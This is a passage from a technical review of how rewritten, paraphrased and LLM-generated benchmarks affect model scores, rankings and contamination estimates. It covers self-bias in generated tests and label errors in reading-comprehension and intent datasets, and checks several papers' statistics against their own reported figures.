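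Sun and colleagues also found that no strategy had significantly higher resistance than the unchanged benchmark on all five datasets, but they tested only 12 of the 20 strategies on all five. Four others require answer options, which GSM8K and RepliQA lack. The researchers tried the four meaning-changing strategies only on ARC and MMLU, where each had significantly higher resistance than the unchanged benchmark.

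A difference that is not statistically significant can still be real, especially in a comparison of only ten models. ITD had higher average resistance than the unchanged benchmark on all five datasets, under both mild and intensive contamination. After intensive contamination, the difference ranged from 2.5 points on MMLU to 13 on RepliQA. The experiment therefore suggests that rewriting gives small and unreliable protection, rather than none.

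### What low fidelity can mean

Sometimes fidelity falls because of label drift, meaning that the rewrite has changed the correct answer. One TruthfulQA question is "At what age can you vote?" The MPA version is about voting in the United States, which makes the original answer wrong.

Sun and colleagues' illustration of MPA contains another damaged label, which they do not mention. The question is how the Sun influences ocean waters, and the stored answer is that it plays a role in creating waves. Another option, that the Sun affects the ocean's salinity, is treated as wrong but is also true, because sunlight evaporates water and leaves the salt behind. A model that chooses the salinity option loses a point for a correct answer.

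In other cases, rewriting makes the question harder. GPT-4o turned a question about the products of one chemical reaction into a comparison with other reactions of the same type. It also gave some new questions doubtful answers. One MMLU item about whether two everyday acts were wrong became a question about the philosophical definition of moral wrong. GPT-4o chose the violation of a universal law as the answer, while a human expert chose the violation of fairness and justice. Since philosophers disagree about the definition, the question may have no single correct answer.

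Fidelity can also fall when the answer and difficulty stay the same, because models are sensitive to wording. One of the 20 strategies only put a meaningless web address before each question, yet fidelity fell to 0.924 on ARC and 0.948 on MMLU. Another reordered the options and updated the stored letter to match, which lowered fidelity to 0.850 on ARC and 0.814 on MMLU. Back-translation scored higher than this reordering, so we cannot tell from its fidelity whether it changed any answers. Sun and colleagues recommend manual checks when fidelity is low, but they do not report how often each cause occurred.

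Fidelity is also hard to compare between benchmarks, because some agreement arises by chance. If a model has accuracy a on both versions and its marks on them are unrelated, expected fidelity is

a² + (1 − a)².

If whether a model answered the original question correctly had no bearing on whether it answered the rewritten one correctly, fidelity would be 0.52 for a model with 60% accuracy on both versions and 0.82 for one with 90%. A model that gets everything wrong both times has a fidelity of 1. Results on RepliQA are close to this extreme. Intensive contamination raised Yi-1.5-34B's accuracy there by 93 points, so the model can have answered at most 7% of the questions correctly beforehand. Every strategy had a fidelity above 0.95 on RepliQA, even translation into Chinese, probably because most models failed most questions in any wording.

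Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, propose a measure that avoids some of these problems. They sample many answers to each question to estimate the probability that the model solves it, then compare this with the clean model's probability. If they sampled only one answer each time, a question that a model solves half the time would get different marks in half of all repeat tests, even with no change to the model or the question. Sun and colleagues avoided random sampling on multiple-choice questions by taking the most probable option, but when two options are nearly tied, a trivial edit can still change which one is chosen.

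Hou and colleagues also group questions by how often the clean model solves them and weight each group equally, so that a large number of questions it almost never solves cannot dominate the result. They designed the measure for methods that suppress memorised answers while a model is writing, but it would suit rewritten tests too. They also point out that new test data can leak once it is public. Evaluators would then have to rewrite it again, risking the cumulative losses seen in the clinical notes.

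### How scores move when only the wording changes

Other researchers have paraphrased benchmarks without contaminating any models. Most found that models scored lower on the paraphrased versions, but some checked much more carefully than others that the original answers still applied.

In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, Navarro Carranza (2025) tested Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B on about 600 ARC questions, before and after the other model had paraphrased them. The answer options stayed the same. Mistral's accuracy fell from 84% to 74% on the easier questions. Its accuracy on the harder questions, and Qwen's on both sets, fell by 6 or 7 points. A minority of questions went from wrong to right. The automatic checks rejected only paraphrases that were empty, unchanged or much too short. Navarro Carranza read some of the paraphrases and found that a few had added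 or omitted information, so part of the fall may come from questions whose correct answer had changed.

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, using GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of almost 53,000 questions. On average, models gave different answers to different wordings of the same question for 15% to 30% of questions, depending on the benchmark. On MMLU, 28 models did worse on the paraphrases, five stayed about the same and one improved. The ranking of models hardly changed, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) above 0.9 on every benchmark. But the models' average accuracy ranged from 24% to 87%, and such large differences are hard to overturn, so the high correlation is little evidence that the order of two models a percentage point apart would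 hold.

Lunardi and colleagues defend their paraphrases indirectly, arguing that the number of different answers rose steadily as they added paraphrases, whatever the order. But that number can never fall when a paraphrase is added, so faulty paraphrases would produce the same pattern. They also note that average accuracy was 54% on both the first and the fifth paraphrase, which shows only that the two were about equally good. Their prompt was risky because it included an instruction to avoid negations, which is difficult for GPT-4o mini to follow when a question asks which option is not true. They left manual checks for later work.

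*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, July 2026) has the best checks on whether paraphrases kept the original meaning. GPT-4.1-mini paraphrased questions from SimpleQA (short factual questions), TruthfulQA, GSM8K and MATH-500 (harder mathematics), all of which required written answers. The same model then judged whether each paraphrase asked for the same information, and a second, smaller model checked that the original and the paraphrase each implied the other. Five people reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic checks on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the dataset.

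Across 13 models, rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by no more than 5 points, but many individual results changed in both directions. Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA with the original wording, and the same when each question was scored by the model's most common result across all wordings. The directional rates that Faghih and colleagues report imply that about 5.7% of the questions went from correct to not correct, and another 5.7% went the other way. The model's result changed on 23% of the questions, but about half of these changes were between a wrong answer and no answer.

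Larger models were more consistent. On GSM8K, the result changed for 18% of questions with the smallest Qwen 3 model and 4% with the largest. Letting the models reason at length reduced the changes further but did not eliminate them. The newest models in the main comparison date from 2025, so current frontier models may be more consistent.

Even these checks let through some faulty paraphrases. On GSM8K, people disagreed with the automatic verdict on 7.6% of pairs. GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o and the largest Qwen 3 model all lost between 4 and 6 points in average accuracy, but their most common results for each question were almost as accurate as before. Faulty paraphrases could explain this if the checks had wrongly accepted all the disputed pairs. A few per question would lower the average without changing the most common result, because most of the paraphrases would still be good.

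Faulty paraphrases do even more damage to the strictest measure, which requires a correct answer to every wording. GPT-4.1 answered 94% of the original GSM8K questions correctly but only 70% in all wordings. There were about eight paraphrases per question. If 7.6% of them were faulty, independently of one another, then

1 − 0.924⁸ = 0.47,

so nearly half of the questions would have at least one bad paraphrase. Faults probably cluster on difficult questions, which would make the true share smaller.

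Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test using only paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted. The share of questions on which GPT-4.1-mini's result changed fell from 2.7% to 1.3%, while GPT-3.5's stayed at about 13%. Much of GPT-4.1-mini's apparent inconsistency may therefore have come from faulty paraphrases, whereas GPT-3.5 was sensitive to wording.

### Is a falling score a sign of memorisation?

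Evaluators often interpret a lower score on a reworded test as evidence that a model had memorised the original. Lunardi and colleagues suspect memorisation because more models lost accuracy on older benchmarks, which have had longer to leak into training data. The correlation was weak (−0.33), not significant, and based on only six benchmarks. Faghih and colleagues object that memorising the original wording cannot explain why models also correctly answer some questions after paraphrasing that they had previously got wrong. But memorisation and sensitivity to wording can occur together, so gains on some questions do not rule out contamination on others.

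Label drift can imitate memorisation as well. Suppose it affects a share e of four-option questions. A model that has memorised nothing has true accuracy a on both versions, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options. Its measured accuracy then falls by

e(a − (1 − a)/3).

With e = 0.05, a model with 90% accuracy loses 4.3 points and one with 50% accuracy loses 1.7. The more accurate model therefore looks more contaminated, although neither was trained on the test data.

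Angulo and colleagues recommend reporting scores on both the original and the altered questions, with margins of error, and treating a gap larger than chance as evidence of memorisation rather than proof. A useful control would be to rewrite similar questions that the model cannot have seen, using the same method. If the model's score falls as much on those, memorisation is unlikely to be the cause.

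## Generated test sets for intent classification

A team can have a language model write a new test set instead of rewording an old one. This is most tempting when no labelled test data exists, for example before a company launches a chatbot. In *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark*, Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad (2024) examined whether generated tests lead to the same conclusions as real ones. For intent classification, the generated tests usually ranked models in nearly the same order as the real tests, but on one of the two datasets the scores were far from the real ones.

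The researchers used six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and 8B, and Mixtral 8x22B and 8x7B. Each model generated a test set for each dataset, and all six then classified the items in every test set without any examples. The two intent datasets were SNIPS, which contains voice-assistant requests in seven classes, and ATIS, which contains transcribed questions about air travel in 17 classes. The generation prompt described the task, included the annotation guidelines if the dataset had any, and gave one real example per intent. The researchers used 200 test items per dataset. They did not have people check whether the generated messages fitted their intents.

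### Scores and rankings

Let m_i(D) be model i's score on the real test D, and m_i(S) its score on the generated test S. For n models, the mean squared performance difference is

MSPD = (1/n) Σ (m_i(D) − m_i(S))², summed over every model i.

The second measure, Spearman's rank correlation, ignores the scores and compares only the order of the models. If d_i is the difference between model i's two ranks, and no models are tied,

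ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (n(n² − 1)).

Spearman's ρ is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. If two adjacent models in a ranking of six swap places, each has a rank difference d of 1, so ρ = 1 − 12/210 ≈ 0.94.

The table shows the results for macro-F1. The typical gap is the square root of the MSPD, which converts it back to F1 points.

| Test written by | SNIPS, MSPD | SNIPS, ρ | ATIS, MSPD | ATIS, typical gap | ATIS, ρ |
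|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.94 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Average over all six tests | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.94 |

An MSPD of 0.11 means that a model's F1 on GPT-4o's version of ATIS was typically 33 points away from its F1 on the real data. The zeros for SNIPS could be any value below 0.005, rounded down, so the typical gap there could be as large as 7 points.

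A generated test can rank models well despite large gaps in F1. If every model's F1 moved by 0.33 in the same direction, the MSPD would be 0.11 and the ranking would not change. Squaring also removes the direction of the change, so the MSPD doesn't show whether the generated test was too easy or too hard.

Maheshwari and colleagues attribute the better scores on SNIPS to its smaller number of intents. Class balance may matter too. Most real ATIS questions are about flights, so a sample of 200 contains very few examples of the rarest intents, and one or two mistakes on a rare intent can change macro-F1 considerably.

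The researchers also tested text similarity, where a model scores how close two sentences are in meaning, and named entity recognition, where it finds and classifies names. The text similarity results mostly resembled those for ATIS, with unreliable scores and fairly good rankings. Entity recognition in political texts showed the opposite pattern. When partly correct matches counted, the MSPD was 0.01 to 0.05, but ρ ranged from 0.09 to 0.71. The paper's conclusion that generated data predicts rankings better than scores fits the intent results but not all the tasks it tested.

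Maheshwari and colleagues recommend averaging results over tests from several generators. On ATIS, the average was no better than Llama-3 70B's test alone. But a team without real data would not know which generator to choose, and averaging keeps it from relying on the worst one alone.

### How much six models can show

Six models can be ranked in 720 ways. Only six of these, the correct order and the five with one pair of neighbours swapped, give a ρ of 0.94 or more. A random ranking would score that high less than 1% of the time, so the agreement on intents is unlikely to be luck.

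The true agreement could still be much lower than 0.94, since a rough 95% interval runs from about 0.55 to 0.99. The seven rows of the table all compare the same six models on the same real messages, so they are not independent confirmations. The order was also partly predictable, because the six models were three pairs of a larger and a smaller model from the same family. As in Lunardi and colleagues' comparison, agreement on models of very different ability is little evidence of agreement on two similar ones, and swapping two neighbours in the ranking would mislead a team choosing between them.

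*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites advice to use at least ten models when comparing benchmarks. It uses 15 models and reports a standard error of about 0.27 for the rank correlation between two unrelated rankings. For six models, the usual formula, 1/√(n − 1), gives 0.45.

*SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) provides a larger and more recent test, though for library subjects rather than intents. Language models wrote 62,899 documents for given catalogue categories. Bommarito ranked 24 embedding models, which convert texts to numbers for a classifier or search system, on these documents and on real texts. The rank correlation was 0.87 for passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of free books, and 0.77 for catalogue records. The scores themselves did not transfer to real texts, and Bommarito warns against using them to estimate accuracy on a real catalogue.

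One reason is that 19% of the generated documents contained the name of their own subject class in the first 200 words, compared with 6% of the Gutenberg passages. Deleting such label words lowered F1 by about 3.4 points on the generated documents and 1.2 on Gutenberg, but it hardly changed the ranking of the models (ρ = 0.99). The label words had helped all the models by similar amounts, so the test could overstate accuracy and still rank the models well.

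Bommarito also shows that rank correlations based on only a few models can be misleading. The correlation between two tasks in the generated data was 0.45 after the first nine models and 0.82 with all 24. The first nine were all small models, so their scores covered only part of the range.

### Do small models favour their own tests?

A model may do better on a test it wrote itself than it deserves, an advantage called self-bias. It can't be measured by simply comparing a model's score on its own test with its scores on other tests, because some tests are easier than others. Maheshwari and colleagues therefore first subtract the average score of all the models on the same test. Let m_K(J) be model K's score on the test written by model J. Its normalised score is

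r_K(J) = m_K(J) − (1/n) Σ m_i(J), summed over every model i,

and its bias factor is

b_K = r_K(K) − (1/(n − 1)) Σ r_K(J), summed over every other generator J.

Suppose a model scores 0.90 on its own test, where the average is 0.80, and 0.70 on each of the others, where the average is 0.65. Its score is 0.20 higher on its own test, but its lead over the average only rises from 0.05 to 0.10, so the bias factor is 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05.

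The paper's numbers do not support its conclusion that smaller models are biased towards their own data and larger ones are not. The table shows the bias factors for the two intent datasets and the mean over all six datasets, as printed and as recalculated from the paper's individual values.

| Model | SNIPS | ATIS | Mean, as printed | Mean, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.020 | +0.113 | +0.033 | +0.033 |
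| GPT-4o-mini | −0.014 | +0.137 | +0.019 | +0.020 |
| Llama-3 70B | +0.001 | +0.007 | −0.095 | −0.016 |
| Llama-3 8B | +0.009 | −0.019 | −0.038 | −0.035 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | +0.016 | +0.058 | +0.016 | +0.016 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | +0.004 | +0.017 | +0.061 | +0.062 |

The printed mean for Llama-3 70B, −0.095, is the sum of its six values. With the correct mean, both Llama models did slightly worse on their own tests, the smaller one by a larger margin. Among the GPT models, the larger had the higher mean, as the paper acknowledges. Only the Mixtral pair supports the claim, and more than half of Mixtral 8x7B's total comes from one text-similarity dataset, on which its bias factor was 0.223. Without that dataset, its mean is 0.030.

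For intent classification, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini have the largest bias factors, both on ATIS. A team choosing between GPT-4o and Llama-3 70B would therefore be unwise to have GPT-4o write an ATIS-style test. The SNIPS values are too small to interpret, since even an accuracy of 90% on 200 items has a margin of error of about 4 points.

Even a large bias factor may reflect the difficulty of the test rather than an advantage from having written it. Strong models usually lead by more on hard tests, because all models score well on easy ones. If GPT-4o happened to write a hard test, its lead would grow even without such an advantage. *BenchBench* (2026) raises a similar objection to its own comparison of model families. Most families did slightly better on questions from their own family, but Claude and Qwen3 did worse, possibly because they had written harder questions.

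Newer and larger models can also have self-bias. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write 200 texts each in Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, languages in which the models write less well, for translation into English. When each model also judged the translations, it ranked itself first. When an independent program scored them, the self-bias was smaller, averaging 0.09 to 0.24 rank places among the three models. It nearly vanished when the source texts were in English.

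Xu and colleagues attribute this to repetitive writing. In languages they handle poorly, the models reused a few patterns, and each model translated its own patterns better than the other models did. Selecting the most varied texts reduced the bias. English messages to a bank should therefore carry less risk than messages in Bemba, although the ATIS results show that English data is not always safe.

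Recent evidence for English is mostly reassuring about whether generated tests favour models from the generator's own family. *DevBench* (2026) compared programming tests from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, after filtering and human review, and found no significant advantage for models from the same family as the generator. In Bommarito's library data, four language models showed no consistent preference for texts from their own family. When *RankJudge* replaced GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.7 as the generator, the rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.92. Excluding the two generators from the ranking raised it to 0.98, so most of the distortion was in the generators' own ranks.

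### Wrong labels as the main source of self-bias

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, tried to find the causes of self-bias. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote tests modelled on two human-made benchmarks, MATH (mathematics) and MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects). The researchers measured each model against a group of reference models:

relative score = model's score / average score of the reference models,

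self-bias = relative score on its own test − relative score on the human-made test.

The average self-bias was 0.103 for mathematics and 0.058 for MMLU-Pro. If the reference models average 60%, a self-bias of 0.103 corresponds to about 6 percentage points.

The researchers changed one part of the test at a time to separate the causes. To isolate style, they had the model paraphrase human-written questions and kept the human answers. To isolate subject matter, they had the model write the questions, but used another model, o3-mini, as a substitute for human experts to reword and answer them. To isolate wrong labels, they used human-written questions and had the model answer them.

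| Source of bias | Mathematics | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Subject matter | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong labels | 0.092 | 0.055 |

Wrong labels were by far the largest source. As with label drift in a paraphrased test, a model that repeats its own mistake is marked correct. If a share e of the labels is wrong, and the generator repeats a share s of them while an equally good model matches only a share t, the generator gains

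e(s − t).

With e = 0.12, s = 0.9 and t = 0.4, the gain is 6 points. The value of e is realistic, since o3-mini judged 12% of the labels in the generated mathematics tests to be wrong, but the values of s and t are invented.

The experiment may overstate the role of labels in an ordinary generated test. The models answered questions that people had written, and they may make more mistakes on those than on questions they write themselves. The three parts also add up to more than the total, so they overlap. Yuan and colleagues did not test intent classification, where the label comes first and the model writes a message to fit it. The same could still happen there if a model writes "I no longer have my card" for the "stolen" intent and later classifies the message as "stolen".

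### Pooling tests from several generators

The remedy that Yuan and colleagues propose starts with three changes to the individual questions. Each generator draws on a list of topics that combines suggestions from all of them, a randomly chosen generator paraphrases each question, and the original generator reconsiders its answer after seeing the others' answers. The researchers then pool the tests, giving more weight to those that agree with the rest. If x^j is the list of models' relative scores on test j, and α_j is the test's weight, the pooled scores are

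x̄ = Σ α_j x^j, summed over every test j.

Each new weight is proportional to the correlation between x^j and x̄, or almost zero if that correlation is negative. The calculation repeats until the weights stop changing.

The table shows self-bias and, in brackets, the correlation between models' scores on generated and human-made tests. The commonsense test is modelled on HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a text.

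| Method | Mathematics | MMLU-Pro | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generator | 0.121 (0.79) | 0.080 (0.68) | 0.110 (0.65) |
| With the three changes | 0.100 (0.84) | 0.052 (0.71) | 0.093 (0.66) |
| Pooled, equal weights | 0.022 (0.92) | 0.008 (0.80) | 0.018 (0.78) |
| Pooled, adjusted weights | 0.014 (0.94) | 0.001 (0.83) | 0.005 (0.81) |

Most of the improvement came from pooling. This is largely dilution, because in a pool of three equal tests each model wrote only a third of the questions. Dilution alone would reduce a self-bias of 0.100 to 0.033, and the researchers measured 0.031 with three generators. With seven, self-bias fell to 0.008. A team could get most of the benefit by mixing tests from several generators, without the elaborate weighting.

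Pooling improves the labels themselves much less. After the generators reconsidered their answers, the share that o3-mini judged correct rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%. Pooling also leaves in mistakes that most generators make, and the weighting may reinforce them because it favours answers the generators agree on. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) also found that combining generators sometimes made models' accuracy scores agree less well with those from the human-made test.

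### Choosing a generator by round robin

Generated tests can also help a team choose which model should write its training data. In *RoSE*, Cegin, Pecher and colleagues (2025) had six open models (4 to 70 billion parameters) write 100 texts per label for sentiment, topic and intent classification in 11 languages. Each prompt contained ten human-written examples, and the procedure resembled that of Pecher and colleagues' later study.

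For every generator K, the researchers trained a small classifier on K's texts and tested it on the texts of the five others. The generator's score is the average,

RoSE(K) = (1/(n − 1)) Σ F1(trained on K, tested on J), summed over every other generator J.

The test excludes K's texts, so learning patterns found only in those texts does not raise a classifier's score. The recommended generator is the one with the highest score.

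The researchers compared their method's recommendation with the generator that was best on human-labelled data. The method chose correctly in 20 of 33 combinations of task and language, compared with 12 for always choosing the largest model and 5 for choosing at random. On average, a classifier trained on data from the recommended generator scored 0.76 F1 points below one trained on data from the best generator. For the largest model, the gap was 2.52 points. When the researchers excluded the largest model, Llama-3 70B, the gap was 1.26 points for their method and 5.78 for choosing the next largest model, which was worse than choosing at random.

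The method depends on the human examples in the prompts. Without them, three of the simpler methods chose better generators. This is probably because the examples make all the generators' output more like real text, so agreement among the generators is also some evidence of similarity to real text. Without examples, the method may just favour the generator that writes most like other language models. Even with examples, its scores correlated only moderately with results on human data (about 0.6), so it is better at finding a good generator than at ranking all six.

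### Search engines and question answering

Research on search engines shows the difference between scores and rankings most directly, because it includes human and generated versions of both the queries and the labels. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) used 82 search queries from a 2023 competition. People wrote 51 of them, GPT-4 wrote 18, and T5, an older language model, wrote 13. Human experts and GPT-4 both rated the relevance of the retrieved passages from 0 to 3.

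The researchers fitted a statistical model to 5,740 scores, with a separate baseline for each search system. The model estimated how the scores depended on the judge, the query's author and the kind of system, while allowing for features such as query length. They used two measures, nDCG and MAP, which both run from 0 to 1 and are higher when a system places relevant passages near the top.

| Effect on a system's score | nDCG | MAP |
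|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 is the judge | +0.207 | +0.069 |
| GPT-4 wrote the query | +0.059 | +0.030 |
| Extra effect of GPT-4 as judge on GPT-based systems | +0.018 (not significant) | +0.032 |

GPT-4's judgments raised scores for systems in general, and the additional increase for GPT-based systems was much smaller, at least on nDCG. The effect of the judge also varied with the length of queries and documents, so the first row does not show the average inflation. Rankings agreed moderately to well with those from the fully human test. Rahmani and colleagues conclude that the bias matters more for a system's score than for comparisons between systems.

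Their graphs also suggest that GPT-based systems gained more than others on queries written by GPT-4, even when the judges were human. They did not test this combination directly in their statistical model, and with only 18 such queries the pattern could easily be due to chance.

Generated test sets can also rank systems differently from human-written ones. Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, studied systems that search a collection of documents and have a language model answer from what they find. They used about 100 human questions and 100 questions from GPT-4o for each of four collections. When they varied only the search settings, both kinds of question usually produced similar rankings of the four versions. When they varied the language model that wrote the answers, the rankings often differed, and some were partly reversed.

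van Elburg and colleagues suggest that the generated questions were simpler and more specific than real ones, and that their style may have favoured GPT-4o, which was also one of the models under test. Search settings change which passages a system finds but not how it writes, so style would matter less in that comparison. The rankings contained only four or five systems, and a single swap among five already lowers the rank correlation they used, Kendall's tau, from 1 to 0.8. The negative correlations in the language-model comparison require more than half of the pairs to change order, so a few close calls are unlikely to explain them.

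## Reading-comprehension tests regenerated by a model

A generated test item can follow the annotation guidelines and have a correct answer but still be easier than one a person would have written. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading-comprehension tests. Most of the new questions met the guidelines, but seven language models scored an average of about 9 points higher on one generated test than on the original, and about 20 points higher on the other.

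### Two tests written by people

CondaQA (Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović, 2022) tests whether a model understands negation. Crowd workers read passages containing words such as "not" or "barely" and wrote questions about something the negated statement implied, so matching words in the question and the passage was not enough to find the answer. They then edited each passage three times, once to reword the negation (a paraphrase edit), once to change what it applies to (a scope edit) and once to remove it (an affirmative edit). To pass, a reader must answer the same question correctly for the original passage and all three edits. People passed on about 81% of questions, and the best model of 2022 passed on 42%.

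DROP tests reasoning about quantities. Its questions require steps such as counting, subtracting or putting events in order. The dataset includes only questions that BiDAF, an early reading-comprehension model, could not answer. Gardner and colleagues later wrote contrast sets for DROP, including "compositional" edits that add a reasoning step to a question.

### Getting valid questions from GPT-4 Turbo

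Gill and colleagues gave the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo the original Wikipedia passages and, at first, the crowd workers' instructions. Only 25% of the CondaQA questions and 63% of the DROP questions it wrote were valid. The researchers then split the task into steps. For CondaQA, the model identified what the negation applied to, reversed it, considered what followed from the reversal, and then wrote a question. For DROP, the prompt included examples of nine kinds of reasoning. The model wrote several candidates per passage, and the researchers kept one that passed a series of automatic checks.

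One of the researchers judged whether items were valid. A CondaQA question had to ask about an implication of the negated statement. A DROP question had to require reasoning about quantities, and the passage could not state the answer directly. The table shows the percentage of valid items from the final prompts.

| Generated item | Valid in a sample of 16 | Valid in a sample of 100 or more |
|---|---|---|
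| CondaQA questions | 81 | 73 |
| CondaQA paraphrase edits | 100 | 97 |
| CondaQA scope edits | 88 | 89 |
| CondaQA affirmative edits | 100 | 98 |
| DROP questions | 100 | 89 |
| DROP compositional edits | 81 | 65 |
| DROP temporal edits (order of events) | 88 | 86 |

The researchers had chosen the prompts based on their results on the small samples, so lower rates on the larger samples were to be expected. Even 16 valid items out of 16 are compatible with a true validity rate of about 80%.

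Gill and colleagues describe generation as orders of magnitude cheaper than crowdsourcing, but checking the output still took considerable work. One researcher judged 421 questions and 926 edits, and crowd workers received $1,744 for 1,242 answers to the generated questions.

### Scores on the human and generated versions

Three crowd workers answered each valid question, and the researchers kept it if at least two agreed. This left 66 DROP questions and 59 CondaQA questions, 44 of which had a clear answer for all four passages. The human versions used the same passages. The table shows average scores over five runs. CondaQA accuracy is for the unedited passages, and DROP scores measure word overlap with the correct answer.

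| Model | CondaQA accuracy, human | CondaQA accuracy, generated | All four passages, human | All four passages, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 73.9 | 79.7 | 40.5 | 44.5 | 61.7 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4o | 70.5 | 78.3 | 32.6 | 50.9 | 62.8 | 83.9 |
| o3-mini | 68.5 | 83.4 | 40.5 | 47.3 | 75.2 | 92.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.5 | 80.3 | 41.9 | 44.1 | 73.2 | 90.3 |
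| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.2 | 81.7 | 54.0 | 39.5 | 71.9 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 81.4 | 81.4 | 53.0 | 40.9 | 52.8 | 75.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.5 | 78.3 | 40.9 | 44.5 | 57.1 | 77.9 |

Every model did better on the generated DROP questions, and six of the seven did better on the generated CondaQA questions. Only Gemini and Llama did worse on the generated version of CondaQA's sets of four passages, mainly because of the affirmative edits. Gill and colleagues looked through the outputs and found no pattern to explain this.

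The DROP gap may partly reflect an unusually hard human sample, which contained only questions for which Gardner and colleagues had written a compositional edit. GPT-4o scored 62.8 on that sample but 83.1 on 1,000 ordinary DROP questions, almost the same as its 83.9 on the generated test. The generated test was 18 points easier than the human sample for o3-mini and 22 for Llama, but only 8 and 4 points easier than a broader set of human questions. The passages may also be hard, in which case the generated questions did lose difficulty. The CondaQA comparison is easier to interpret because scores on the human sample were close to those on the full dataset.

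The selection of questions may also have contributed. Discarding generated questions on which crowd workers disagreed removes ambiguous questions, but probably some hard ones too. With about 60 questions in each version, the margin of error for a single model's gap is about 15 points. The paper's significance tests account for variation between runs but not for the choice of questions, because all five runs used the same ones.

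### Why a label audit misses lost difficulty

One DROP passage describes an American football match between the Detroit Lions and the St. Louis Rams. A human-written question asks how many yards longer the last touchdown was than the first. The reader has to separate the touchdowns from the field goals, put them in order and subtract 1 yard from 5. GPT-4 Turbo's question asks how many touchdowns Kevin Smith scored. A model can answer this without counting, because the passage calls Smith's last touchdown "his second of the game".

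A strict reviewer might reject the generated question for that reason, but it would pass a label audit because 2 is the correct answer and the audit does not measure difficulty.

Expert review did not reveal the problem either. Gill and colleagues showed 16 language-processing researchers pairs of human and generated items and asked which better met the guidelines. For CondaQA questions, reviewers preferred the generated item in 11 of 31 pairs and the human one in 10. For DROP questions, they preferred the generated item in 8 of 32 pairs and the human one in 6. They clearly favored human-written items only for compositional edits, by 11 to 6.

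Gill and colleagues conclude that researchers inspecting the data may not notice the difference in difficulty. The study did not test this directly, because it did not collect judgements of which item was harder, and difficulty for a particular model was not the goal under the CondaQA instructions. It does show that reviewers following the guidelines can prefer the easier item. *CHIMERA* (2026) reports a similar preference among model judges, which ranked science problems written by GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro above expert-written ones for clarity and depth of reasoning. That comparison did not measure how hard the problems were to solve.

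### Possible causes

The study included models from other developers to test for self-bias, an advantage for the model that wrote the questions. GPT-4 Turbo gained 6 points on the CondaQA questions it had written, less than the average of 9, and its gain on DROP was close to average. Self-bias therefore cannot explain why the tests were easier for almost every model.

Obvious cues are a more promising explanation. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, studied them by having models recreate part of SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs. For each picture caption, a model wrote one sentence that followed from it, one that might be true and one that contradicted it. The researchers then trained BERT to predict each sentence's label without seeing the caption. Guessing would be right about 33% of the time, but BERT was right 72% of the time on the human-written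 sentences and 86% to 96% of the time on those by GPT-4, Llama-2 70B and Mistral 7B.

The labels were mostly correct. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of the human ones. But GPT-4 reused an easy way to write contradictions. For a caption about two women hiking, it wrote that they were swimming in a pool, and "swimming in a pool" appeared more than 10,000 times in the training set it generated. Each contradiction was valid, but the repetition let a classifier learn to predict "contradiction" whenever swimming was mentioned.

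Nobody tested whether models could answer the generated DROP and CondaQA questions without the passages, although this would be easy to do. One CondaQA pair suggests that they might answer some of them. The passage says that the star Sigma Octantis is barely visible on a clear night. The human question asks whether inexperienced sailors could use it to find their direction to within one degree on a cloudless night, which requires two facts from the passage. The generated question asks whether it would be reliable under cloudy skies or light pollution, so a model could guess "no" without reading the passage. *MS-Exam-Gen* (2026), a set of generated exam questions on multiple sclerosis scans, had the same problem. Some valid items gave away their answers, and models scored higher on questions meant to combine several sources than on those classed as hard.

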